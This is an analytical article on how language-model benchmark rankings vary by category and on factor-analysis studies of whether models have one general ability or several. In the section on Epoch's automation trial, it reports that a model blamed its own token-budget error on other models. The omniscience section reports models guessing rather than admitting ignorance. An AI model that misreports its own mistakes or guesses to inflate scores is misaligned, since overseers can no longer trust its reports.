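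On average, a model's accuracy varied by 3.4 points between the four methods in English and by 5.0 points in Korean. The ranks also changed, which needn't follow from changes in accuracy, since an easier mix may help every model equally. With 15 models and six pairs of methods, there were 90 comparisons in each language, and a model's ranks differed significantly in 48 of them in English and 49 in Korean. These counts are weak evidence of how large the changes were, because with 100 repetitions even a shift of a fraction of a place can be statistically significant.

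The researchers then built tests for five imaginary products and compared the results with a general test's. One was a legal chatbot that needed legal knowledge, reasoning and free-form answers. On its test, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model overtook the 80-billion-parameter one for first place, and Google's Gemma 3 12B replaced another Qwen model in the top five. For a guide to traditional Korean art, the top two stayed the same, but two of the other three models in the top five were different.

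A company using the general test would still have shortlisted four of the five best legal candidates. The published comparison also lists ranks without scores, so a tiny difference may have changed the winner. It doesn't establish that the new winner would make a better legal chatbot, because that would require testing both models with people who have legal questions.

### What Arena's voters prefer

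Arena compared its category leaderboards in 2024 using Kendall correlations. The coding, math and hard-prompt rankings resembled each other more than they resembled the creative writing ranking. The instruction-following ranking was closest to the overall ranking. But all the correlations were fairly high, and Arena described the differences between categories as "on the smaller side, although not insignificant".

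Two rankings can be highly correlated and still order the best models very differently. A leaderboard of 100 models has 4,950 pairs, only 45 of which are within the top ten. If another category had the same ranking but with the top ten reversed, the Kendall correlation would still be 0.98, even though anyone choosing between two of the top ten models would find them in opposite order in the two rankings.

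Some models of that period had clear specialties. OpenAI's o1-mini did well on math and hard prompts but struggled with creative writing. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was exceptionally good at creative writing but weak at coding. Yi-Lightning, a Chinese model, handled complex prompts well but was worse at following basic instructions, unless they had a creative element.

The following year, LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories* sorted prompts into 23 fields of work, adapted from the US government's list of occupations. Software made up about 28% of prompts, writing and language 25%, and the sciences 17%. Anthropic's Claude models led in software and mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in writing and science, while OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 scored well in medicine.

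To find the best generalist, LMArena recalculated the ratings so that each of the eight largest fields counted equally. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 1450 points, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 with 1445, o3 with 1441 and GPT-5 with 1440. The order of the four is uncertain, because these ratings have margins of error of 5 to 7 points, and a model with a 10-point lead wins only 51% of battles. A user with a specific job would probably learn more from the ranking for that field.

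Rankings also change when the prompts get harder. Among the top 30 models, the gap between first and last place was 84 points on expert prompts, compared with 56 on random samples of all prompts. The samples had the same number of votes as the expert set because small samples spread ratings out by chance. With these gaps, the first model should beat the thirtieth 62% of the time on expert prompts and 58% on the random samples.

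GPT-4o was seventh on the generalist list but outside the top 30 on expert prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without extended reasoning, was 28th on the generalist list and third on expert prompts. Its third place is uncertain because the model was new and had few votes. Its expert rating had a margin of error of 36 points, so its true place could have been anywhere from first to sixteenth.

Those models are now more than a year old, so their rankings are little help in choosing a model today. But they show that a model can be popular for everyday questions and much less popular for difficult ones.

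### Who leads in late 2026

When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5.0 of its Intelligence Index on October 27, six different models led its nine tests:

| Category | Test | Leader | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Rating of 1812 |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Gemini 4 Argon | 78% |
| | GDP.pdf | Muse Wonder Full | 33% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 46% |
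| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 67% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | GPT-6 Astra | 63% |
| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | GPT-6 Astra | 72% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Claude Opus 5.5 | 48 |
| | HLE-Diamond | Claude Opus 5.5 | 68% |

Opus 5.5 led the overall index with 58 points, one more than GPT-6 Astra. These totals don't show that GPT-6 Astra was 11 points ahead on the physics problems in CritPt, or that Opus was 4 points ahead on both FrontierCode and HLE-Diamond.

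Even the score on a single test can hide which abilities separate two models. On HLE-Diamond, the expert-level exam, Opus and GPT-6 Astra each got 78% of the reasoning questions right. Opus led overall because it scored 58% on the knowledge questions, compared with 50% for GPT-6 Astra. Its higher exam score is therefore not evidence that it reasons better.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, is a more extreme case. It led Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the two coding tests, although its overall score was only 46. On FrontierCode, the other coding test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the highest score of any open-weight model, 28%. Artificial Analysis counts Kimi as open-weight, so Kimi scored at most 28%, at least 18 points behind Opus. An average of the two coding tests would hide this difference, just as an overall score hides differences between categories.

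By mid-November, newer models had taken several of these places. Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first overall and GPT-6.2 Astra second in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Fable led in CritPt, HLE-Diamond and factual accuracy, while GPT-6.2 Astra led in Terminal-Bench-Science. Fable also came first on FrontierCode in Anthropic's own comparison, and Gemini 4 Neon was nearly tied with Muse Wonder Full on GDP.pdf.

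The November update also shows that a model's overall score can rise while its score in one category stays flat or falls. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points higher on the index than GPT-6 Astra, but no higher on Artificial Analysis' separate index for coding agents. A smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, gained 2 points overall and lost 3 in coding, mostly because it left key facts out of its answers on one question-and-answer test. A programmer who upgraded because of the overall scores might see no benefit.

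Epoch AI's index has a similar split. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. A gap of two or three points in a single comparison could be chance. However, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that in most generations, Claude models had done better in software engineering than their overall level predicted, a pattern unlikely to arise by chance. The weakness in math has been less stable, and Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored within a point of their overall level in math.

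Effort settings can matter more than any of these differences. Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the Artificial Analysis index at maximum effort but 35 at low effort. Claude Haiku 5.5, a much smaller model, scored 36 at maximum effort.

### A tie on benchmarks and a gap at work

Rankings by category can show differences only in the categories that somebody tests. Benchmarks mostly contain tasks that are easy to grade, and much office work isn't easy to grade. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave six models tasks that Epoch AI's employees do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They graded the results against the standards that apply to employees. A score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place with an average of 65%.

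In November, Hong reported results for newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. No model fully met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached contractor level at analyzing a data center.

The October results suggest a possible source of such a gap. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it gave them too small a token budget, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models rather than as its own mistake. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a chart with so much information that it was hard to read.

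If benchmarks rarely test this kind of judgment, no choice of weights can make their overall score reflect it. But the 17-point gap comes from one organization's work, and one bad decision can make a model fail several grading criteria at once. Hong and colleagues also warn that a model may earn its points on the easier criteria, so 82% doesn't mean Fable can do 82% of the job. They removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Dropping tasks that models mastered makes the remaining set harder, so scores from different months may not be comparable.

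### What models do when they don't know

Overall scores can also hide how a model behaves when it doesn't know something. If a test gives points for right answers and takes none away for wrong ones, a model can raise its score by guessing. Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced AA-Omniscience, then a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, to penalize guessing. One of its measures is a "hallucination rate". Of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, this is the share on which it gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

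Artificial Analysis put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in November 2026. Its October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. Of the other 40, the first model answers 59% incorrectly (about 24) and the second 4% (about 2), and they leave the rest unanswered. Although their accuracy is the same, 28% of the first model's answers are wrong, compared with 3% of the second's. In practice, the difference also depends on how much each model knows. GPT-6.2 Astra has the second-highest accuracy on the test, so it has fewer opportunities to guess than a less knowledgeable model would.

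This difference barely affects the index, because avoiding hallucinations counts for only 5% of the total. If the index simply subtracts the hallucination rate from 100%, the 55-point difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon changes the overall score by less than 3 points. GPT-6.2 Astra scores about 62 on the index and Gemini 4 Carbon scores 60, but the two are very different for someone who looks up facts and can't check them.

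A model's tendency to guess can also change quickly between releases. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a drop in this rate from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. That suggests the rate depends a good deal on how developers train a model to respond when it is uncertain, and a profile that includes it needs updating with every release.

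### When one model wins everywhere

Categories arguably matter less than these examples suggest, because most reversals in rank happen between models of similar strength. A much stronger model usually wins in every broad category, as GPT-4 did on MT-Bench.

The figures from *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* allow a rough estimate of how fast reversals disappear. A profile gap of 4.7 points is about what one would get if the differences between two models varied from category to category with a standard deviation of 6 points. If these differences follow a bell curve centered on the overall gap, the weaker model's chances are:

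| Overall gap | Chance that the weaker model leads in a given category |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 43% |
| 5 points | 20% |
| 10 points | 5% |
| 15 points | Less than 1% |

When two models are 1 point apart overall, the overall ranking is almost useless for predicting which will score higher in a particular category. A buyer could rely on the overall ranking alone if the gap were 15 points. The exact figures would differ for other models and tests, and results in narrow categories are harder to predict than results in broad ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 despite being 12 points behind it overall.

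Recent results on difficult professional tasks support the case for an overall ranking. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance and biology. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 16.4%, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, the best model from any other company, 10.9%. The researchers conclude that Google's models are clearly behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's in almost every field.

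One exception is biology, where Gemini 4 Neon came first. Kan and colleagues think this is probably because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refuse more biology tasks for safety reasons. If so, a biologist would still benefit from choosing Neon, but a researcher couldn't use the ranking to compare the models' knowledge of biology.

Another exception is GPT-6.2 Astra, which they describe as bad at software engineering although it ranks first overall. Each field has only about 19 tasks, so one task changes a field's score by about 5 points. Even on all 206 tasks, Astra's 2.9-point lead over Fable is smaller than its standard error, which is nearly 4 points if the two scores are treated as independent. Its 8.4-point lead over Gemini 4 Carbon is more convincing.

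The best model overall may be too expensive, and the affordable ones may have overall scores close enough for categories to matter again. In October, Opus 5.5 cost $10.04 per task on the Artificial Analysis index and GPT-6.1 Sol cost $1.27. Sol was 3 points behind overall but scored 69% on CritPt to Opus's 61%. An 8-point difference on 40 physics problems could easily be chance, but a physicist would have little reason to pay eight times as much for the model with the higher overall score.

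## Whether the categories measure separate abilities

One model can score higher than another in biology and lower in law even if biology and law aren't separate abilities. A single general ability might account for nearly all of the scores, with small deviations that depend on the particular tests. Or coding, reasoning and writing might be separate abilities that models have in different amounts. Researchers try to find out which is closer to the truth by checking which scores rise and fall together across many models.

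### Correlation, components and factors

Here are five invented models:

| | Understanding | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Model P | 20 | 15 |
| Model Q | 40 | 30 |
| Model R | 70 | 70 |
| Model S | 75 | 60 |
| Model T | 80 | 65 |

The correlation between two sets of scores, *x* and *y*, measures how closely they move together:

$$r = \frac{\sum (x - \bar{x})(y - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y - \bar{y})^2}}$$

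The averages are 57 and 48. Model P is 37 points below the first and 33 below the second, so it adds 37 × 33 = 1,221 to the top of the fraction. All five models together add 2,420. The sums of squares on the bottom are 2,680 and 2,330, so *r* is 0.97. A value of 1 would mean that the scores move together perfectly, 0 would mean that they are unrelated, and −1 would mean that one falls as the other rises.

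Epoch AI calculated correlations between models' ranks, rather than their raw scores, on 17 benchmarks that it sorted into math, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. (A later paragraph on Epoch's page swaps the two figures, probably by mistake.) The categories therefore capture some real differences, but benchmarks from different categories, such as coding and math, are nearly as closely related as benchmarks from the same category.

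These two medians are enough for a small example. Suppose there are two coding and two math benchmarks, with exactly these correlations:

| | Coding 1 | Coding 2 | Math 1 | Math 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding 1 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Coding 2 | 0.79 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Math 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Math 2 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 1 |

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the four scores that captures the most variance, or spread between models. Here that sum weights all four benchmarks equally. Its share of the variance is the sum of any row divided by the number of benchmarks, 3.15 ÷ 4, or 79%. The second component is the sum of the coding scores minus the math scores, and it captures (1 + 0.79 − 0.68 − 0.68) ÷ 4, or 11%. The last two components capture about 5% each.

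Factor analysis separates the variance that benchmarks share from the variance unique to each one. In this example, a general factor accounts for 68% of each benchmark's variance, which is the share common to coding and math. A coding or math factor accounts for another 11%, so two benchmarks of the same kind share 79%. The remaining 21% is unique to each benchmark and includes measurement error. A benchmark's loading on a factor is how strongly its scores depend on that factor. Here, the loading is the square root of the factor's share of variance, which is 0.82 for the general factor and 0.33 for the coding or math factor.

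Published percentages are easy to confuse because different measures can give different figures for the same table. In the example, the first component captures 79% of the total variance. The general factor accounts for 68% of the total variance and 86% (0.68 ÷ 0.79) of the common variance, which excludes unique variance.

The number of factors can be misleading too. A model with no general factor, only a coding factor and a math factor correlated at 0.86, fits the same table equally well. The same data can therefore be described as "one general ability with small deviations" or as "two highly correlated abilities". How strongly the abilities correlate matters more than how many there are. School testers stop reporting separate subscores when the correlation is above about 0.86.

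### Three factors, then one

Burnell and colleagues took their 27 tasks from HELM and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. They named their three factors comprehension (33% of the variance), language modeling (31%) and reasoning (17%). Comprehension covered summarizing news articles and answering questions about a passage. Language modeling meant predicting the next piece of a text, which models learn to do in their initial training. Reasoning covered math problems and pattern puzzles.

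The three factors were only moderately related, with correlations of 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning, 0.43 between comprehension and language modeling, and 0.22 between language modeling and reasoning. Models with extra training in following instructions tended to be better at reasoning (correlation 0.44) and worse at language modeling (−0.50). These opposite correlations are hard to explain if all the tasks depend on a single ability.

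But 29 models are very few for this kind of analysis, and 21 of them came from three companies: OpenAI, Cohere and AI21. One standard measure of how well the factors fit the data was 0.70, when it should be at least 0.9. Some of the loadings were also odd. A test of social bias had one of the highest loadings on reasoning, while neither of the two deductive reasoning tasks loaded strongly on it. A second statistical method, better suited to small samples, did produce three similar factors. None of the tasks involved programming, and the closest to writing were the two summarization tasks, which loaded on comprehension, so the study can't show whether coding and writing are separate abilities.

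In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) used a much larger sample. They started with 3,862 models from the website Hugging Face and removed near-copies, leaving 591. Their 12 tests were supposed to measure four abilities from the theory of human intelligence that *A Definition of AGI* also uses: on-the-spot reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of specific fields.

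The four-ability version failed because it produced negative variances, which are impossible. The version that worked had a general factor and one narrower factor, which combined reading with knowledge. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40–50% in people. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45–0.50 in people.

The choice of tests probably inflated these figures. The three knowledge tests correlated with each other at 0.98 or 0.99, and the tests of European and US history correlated at 0.97. A set of tests that measures nearly the same thing several times is almost guaranteed to produce a strong general factor. The tests of "reading and writing" were also all multiple-choice, so they didn't require any writing.

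### The same pattern in newer models

A general factor also appears in more recent and more varied data. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analyzed scores from Artificial Analysis for 156 models on ten benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) used a similar method in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, testing 60 models on 44 tasks, and found eight factors. They had two language models suggest names for the factors, such as "long-document comprehension" and "graduate-level reasoning". The factors often did not match the usual categories. Two question-answering tests, GPQA and TriviaQA, loaded on different factors. Symbolic math and a test of faithful summaries loaded on the same one, apparently because both require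 precision.

The difference between eight factors and one comes partly from the rules for counting factors. Haznitrama and colleagues used parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than expected from random data. Maimon and colleagues used a looser rule, which keeps any factor that explains more variance than a single test does, and also aimed to cover 85% of the variance. They also treated the factors as uncorrelated, which spreads what all the tasks share across several skills instead of collecting it in one general factor. They don't claim that eight is the only correct number.

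*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) has the largest collection of benchmarks, with scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, published up to May 2026. Most models have scores on only some of the benchmarks, so the table contains 2,604 scores, 23.3% of the possible total. To find out how many factors are needed to explain the scores, the researchers hid some of them and predicted them from the rest. The predictions were most accurate with two factors.

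The first factor is general capability. All 133 benchmarks load on it in the same direction and to a similar degree. The second factor separates kinds of tasks, with long documents and coding at one end, and competition math and web research by AI agents at the other. It doesn't rank models by strength, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet score higher on it than the much stronger GPT-5.5.

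Models may have more than two abilities even though two factors predict best. The table has an average of 31 scores per model and 20 per benchmark, and a weak third factor could exist but be impossible to estimate from so little data. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also checked smaller tables with no gaps, in which two components explained over 90% of the variance. But the table with the most benchmarks, 13, covers only six models, and six models can differ from their average in at most five independent ways. The second factor may also partly reflect the age of the tests, since one end includes older coding tests such as MBPP+ and the other includes two math contests from 2026.

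In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Burnham found a similar pair of components in data from 39 benchmarks. The first accounts for about half of the variance and gives every listed benchmark a positive weight. The second, which is only borderline significant, gives positive weights to tests of computer use and office work and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard math. Burnham couldn't interpret the second component until a colleague recognized the pattern as Claude's. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

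Four of the five models at the coding end of Zeng and Papailiopoulos' second factor are also Claude models. However, their factor puts research by AI agents at the opposite end from Claude, while Burnham's puts computer tasks done by agents at the same end as Claude. Both analyses find a difference between models that general capability doesn't explain, and Claude models stand out on it in both, but the analyses differ on what it is.

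| Study | Models | Tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors, 82% of the variance together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor, 65.6% of the variance, and one narrower factor |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Eight factors |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor, 75% of the variance |
| Epoch AI | Not stated | 39 | One large component, about half of the variance, and "Claudiness" |
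| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 84 | 133 | Two factors predict missing scores best |

(Zeng and Papailiopoulos quote Ilić and Gignac's result as 85%. The original paper gives 65.6% and shows the calculation: the squared loadings add up to 7.87, and there are 12 tests.)

### How a wide range of models raises correlations

A high correlation across all models can disappear among the few a buyer would consider. In the first example, understanding and coding have a correlation of 0.97, mostly because P and Q are bad at both. Among the three best models, R, S and T, the correlation is −0.5. Only the second figure helps a buyer who has already ruled out P and Q.

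Epoch AI warns that the range of models tested can affect how closely the benchmarks in its data agree. One benchmark has results for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank models so far apart in the same order. Another covers only models released since December 2024, which different tests are more likely to rank differently.

*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) examines Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked openly available models on six tests, and reports that the correlation between two of the tests changed sign depending on which models were included. The two tests were MATH, a set of competition problems, and MuSR, a set of multi-step reasoning problems, and both could reasonably go under "reasoning" in a profile. Across all 4,576 models the correlation was about +0.5. In a selection of 188 mostly well-known models it was −0.64,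 so models in that group that were better at one test tended to be worse at the other.

Differences in model size explain much of the contrast between the two groups, but not the negative correlation, which was still −0.63 after the researchers adjusted for size. The correlation may come from how developers trained these models or from how the 188 were selected. One pair of tests in one unusual group is not enough to establish a general relationship between math and reasoning.

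An overall score can't represent both tests in such a group. Sha and Zhao prove that if two tests have a correlation of *ρ*, no weighted average of them with positive weights can have a correlation with both that is higher than

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + \rho}{2}}$$

For Epoch's median of 0.68 between categories, this is 0.92, so an average would represent both tests well. For −0.64 it is only 0.42.

Sha and Zhao also measure how many independent scores a set of tests effectively provides. They square the sum of the components' variances and divide the result by the sum of the squared variances. In the example with four benchmarks, the variances are 3.15, 0.43, 0.21 and 0.21, which gives 16 ÷ 10.2, or about 1.6. The leaderboard's six tests gave about 1.7. Sha and Zhao then sorted the models by total score and repeated the calculation in groups of 500. The result was 2.65 for the weakest models, 1.40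 for those in the upper middle and 2.52 for the strongest. Test scores were therefore less closely correlated among the strongest models, which are the ones people usually have to choose between, than among those in the upper middle.

Large samples can also be less varied than they look. Xie, Xu and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.916 between 56 MMLU subjects across 4,272 models (*LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, 2026). But about 98% of the models were community-made variants of a fairly small number of original models. Thousands of slightly altered copies may give a precise estimate of how the originals differ, but they add little evidence about how abilities can combine in general.

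#### Adjusting for size

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to remove the effect of size. The thesis uses 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, such as tracking shuffled objects and recognizing sarcasm. For each task, Kearns fitted a curve that predicts a model's score from its number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model, and the usual measure of its size). Kearns then subtracted the predicted scores from the actual ones to get how much better or worse each model did than others of its size. This adjustment lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

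Size therefore explains part of the general pattern but leaves much of it unexplained. Among models of the same size, those that do well on one puzzle still tend to do well on the others, perhaps because they had better training data.

Kearns compared several factor models. In a standard one, a dominant factor accounted for 72% of the common variance. In the new "structured capabilities model", which lets a language model's size influence each ability, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The first covers simple counting and parsing, the second covers reasoning steps and feeling for language, and the third covers keeping track of changes over several steps. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor in the standard model mostly reflected size.

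The results don't support that conclusion very well. Unlike the standard model, the new one includes size and transforms the scores to allow for an S-shaped relationship between ability and score. Kearns also ran a version with the transformation but without size, and its factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, nearly the same split. This suggests that the transformation, rather than the inclusion of size, broke up the dominant factor.

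Including size improved two statistics that favor simple models, but it made the direct measures of fit slightly worse. The structured model also predicted scores on unseen tasks with a lower average error than an established method (1.16 compared with 1.47). It was more accurate on 12 of 19 tasks, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

#### Adjusting for release date

Companies rarely publish the size of their leading models, so *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) adjusts for release date instead. It uses Artificial Analysis' July 2026 scores for the 96 model versions with results on all 12 benchmarks, counting each effort setting as a separate version. The largest of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the common variance. After Zhu removed the part of each score that release date could predict, the largest factor's share was 59.6%.

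The drop of 14.9 points has a 95% interval from −5.3 to 32.7, so it could be zero. With only one version of each model, the drop was 24.1 points. Release date also reflects real progress, because newer models have better data and training. Removing its effect shows what the tests measure among models of the same age, which is the right comparison for a buyer but doesn't disprove the general factor.

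Zhu also tried a transformation similar to Kearns's. It raised the first factor's share to 91.8%, whereas in Kearns's data the dominant factor broke up. The data and exact methods differ, but because a technical choice can shift the result in either direction, there is good reason not to rely on any one study's count of factors.

### What two factors leave out

Zeng and Papailiopoulos built a tool called BenchPress that fills in missing scores. It first converts percentages to a scale that spreads out values near 0 and 100. Each prediction then has four parts:

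$$\text{score} = \text{overall average} + \text{model's level} + \text{benchmark's level} + \text{two-factor correction}$$

The first three parts are the grand mean, model level and category difficulty, as in the earlier split of a score. The two factors are meant to predict the fourth part, the interaction, which forms a model's profile.

When the researchers hid half of each model's scores, BenchPress predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points. When it was given scores on five well-chosen benchmarks, its median error on the rest was 3.9 points. For newly released models, the median error was 4.8 points when BenchPress used only older data and five known scores. A developer who wants a rough estimate of a new model's performance could save a lot of money by running a few benchmarks and predicting the rest.

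BenchPress is much less useful for choosing between leading models. When version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis index came out, Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 4 points on both FrontierCode and HLE-Diamond. If BenchPress's errors followed a bell curve, a median error of 4.6 points would mean a standard deviation of about 6.8, and the error in the predicted gap between two models would have a standard deviation of about 9.6. BenchPress would then rank the better model first only about 66% of the time when the true lead is 4 points, and about 98% of the time when it is 20 points. These estimates are rough, because large errors are more common than a bell curve implies and the errors for two similar models may partly cancel out.

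Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that the completed table keeps 92.1% of the pairwise rankings on each benchmark. But this figure allows a margin of five points on the true scores, so it is weak evidence about pairs with close scores.

Part of the 4.6-point median error is noise rather than hidden strengths and weaknesses. The same model's score can vary by 1 to 3 points between runs, and testing it with different software can change the result by more than 5 points. The published scores also come from many sources with different settings. The error combines this noise with any real specialties that the two factors can't represent, and the median doesn't show how much there is of each. Two factors can therefore explain over 90% of the variance while a buyer still needs the separate scores, because most of the variance is between strong and weak models, which the buyer can already tell apart.

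### One number or four

The Epoch Capabilities Index, the research group's overall ranking, is built on the idea that one number per model is enough. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method, which can compare models that haven't taken the same tests:

$$\text{score}(m, b) = \sigma(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b))$$

*C* is the capability of model *m*, *D* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and *α* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. *σ* is the logistic function from Arena's style control, which here keeps predictions between 0 and 100%. As with Arena's ratings, a computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best fit the known results.

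On the original scale, GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65 and GPT-4o had 1.77. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, the formula predicts a score of *σ*(1.3), or 79%, for GPT-5 and *σ*(−0.46), or 39%, for GPT-4o. A model whose capability equals the difficulty would score 50%.

Ho and colleagues say that a single number can't fully capture a model's capabilities. They chose it because it was simple and they wanted to see how well it would work. A single number fits well for most benchmarks with plenty of data, but there are exceptions. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. This resembles Burnham's "Claudiness", but doesn't independently confirm it, because both analyses use Epoch's data.

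One could extend the formula to four axes by replacing *C* with a general capability plus an adjustment for the benchmark's category:

$$\text{score}(m, b) = \sigma(\alpha_b (C_m + S_{m,k} - D_b))$$

Here *k* is the category of benchmark *b*, such as coding, and *S* is how much better or worse the model is in that category than its general level predicts. The four values of *S* would be the model's profile. Epoch already publishes separate scores for math and software engineering, which is a step toward such a profile.

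The main obstacle is that models have too few benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models, or about seven per model, which would be fewer than two per axis. In the example with two coding and two math benchmarks, subtracting a math score from a coding score cancels out the general factor and leaves the category factors (11% of each benchmark's variance) and the unique parts (21%). With one benchmark per category, only about a third of the variance in the gap between coding and math reflects the categories, and the rest is specific to the two tests. With five benchmarks per category, the categories' share would be about 72%.

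A four-axis index would therefore have to pull each *S* toward zero unless several benchmarks supported it. It would also need a rule for lining up the axes, because the scores alone can't show whether a typical model is better at coding or at writing. The simplest rule is to set the average *S* in each category to zero across a named group of models. Writing would be the hardest axis to score, because few writing benchmarks have a fixed standard and ratings from votes don't fit a formula that predicts scores between 0 and 100%.

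### "Deep" and "contingent" explanations

Burnham gives two possible reasons why one dimension explains so much. In Burnham's "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise that ability, which improves performance on all the tasks at once. In the "contingent" world, models have many abilities that take separate work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do everything, so developers pay for work on all the abilities.

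Some AI systems have had a single narrow skill, while others have had a broad range of skills. AlphaGo, the Go program from Google DeepMind, was better than any human at Go but couldn't do anything else. Early language models learned to predict text from the web and then beat specialized systems at many language tasks.

High correlations can't settle the question because both explanations predict them. In its article, Epoch AI treats Claudiness as a little evidence for the contingent view, since Anthropic concentrated on agents and coding, and its models became exceptional at those but not at advanced math. Epoch AI sees stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on specialized training data, which would be less necessary if every improvement spread to everything else. But it acknowledges that developers might spend this way even if training on one task does help with others.

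The article proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, making sure that no model has trained on it, and checking whether its scores follow general capability. They should in the deep world, but they needn't in the contingent world, because no developer has invested in that ability yet. It is hard to know what counts as unusual for a model when developers don't disclose the training data. Tests on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which could make unusual weaknesses look more common than they are.

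Haznitrama and colleagues come fairly close to running this test. They adapted three psychological tests designed for people: completing visual patterns, searching boxes for hidden tokens, and working out a sorting rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the combined score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average score on standard benchmarks, as the deep explanation predicts. But scores on the picture version of the pattern puzzles correlated with that average at only 0.09, which the contingent explanation allows.

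Ten models are too few to decide between the two. The 95% interval for a correlation of 0.09 runs from about −0.57 to 0.68, which includes Epoch's median for benchmarks in different categories. The low correlation may also reflect difficulty with images rather than reasoning, since the models generally did worse on images than on text. The pattern puzzles date from the 1930s, so models may well have seen similar ones in training.

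An experiment would be more convincing than these correlations. A developer could train separate copies of one model on coding, math and writing, then measure all three abilities in each copy. If training on coding raised writing scores about as much as training on writing did, that would support the deep explanation. If each copy improved only at the task it was trained on, that would support the contingent one. The result could easily fall in between, with coding training improving math but not fiction.

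The answer affects how long a profile stays useful. In a deep world, the differences between a model's category scores would be mostly noise. In a contingent world, they would largely reflect what its developer chose to work on, and could change with the next release. That would easily explain Claude's weakness in math, which nearly vanished in Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

### Two tests of validity that disagree

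Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Zhu checked the construct validity of four benchmarks of paid professional work and tool use, including GDPval and Terminal-Bench, in two ways and got opposite results.

The structural test was whether the four "economic" benchmarks form a factor of their own, and they did not. Under the rule Zhu had fixed in advance, the data supported just one factor, even after the adjustment for release date. The four benchmarks did group together when Zhu forced the analysis to produce three factors, but no rule for counting factors justified three.

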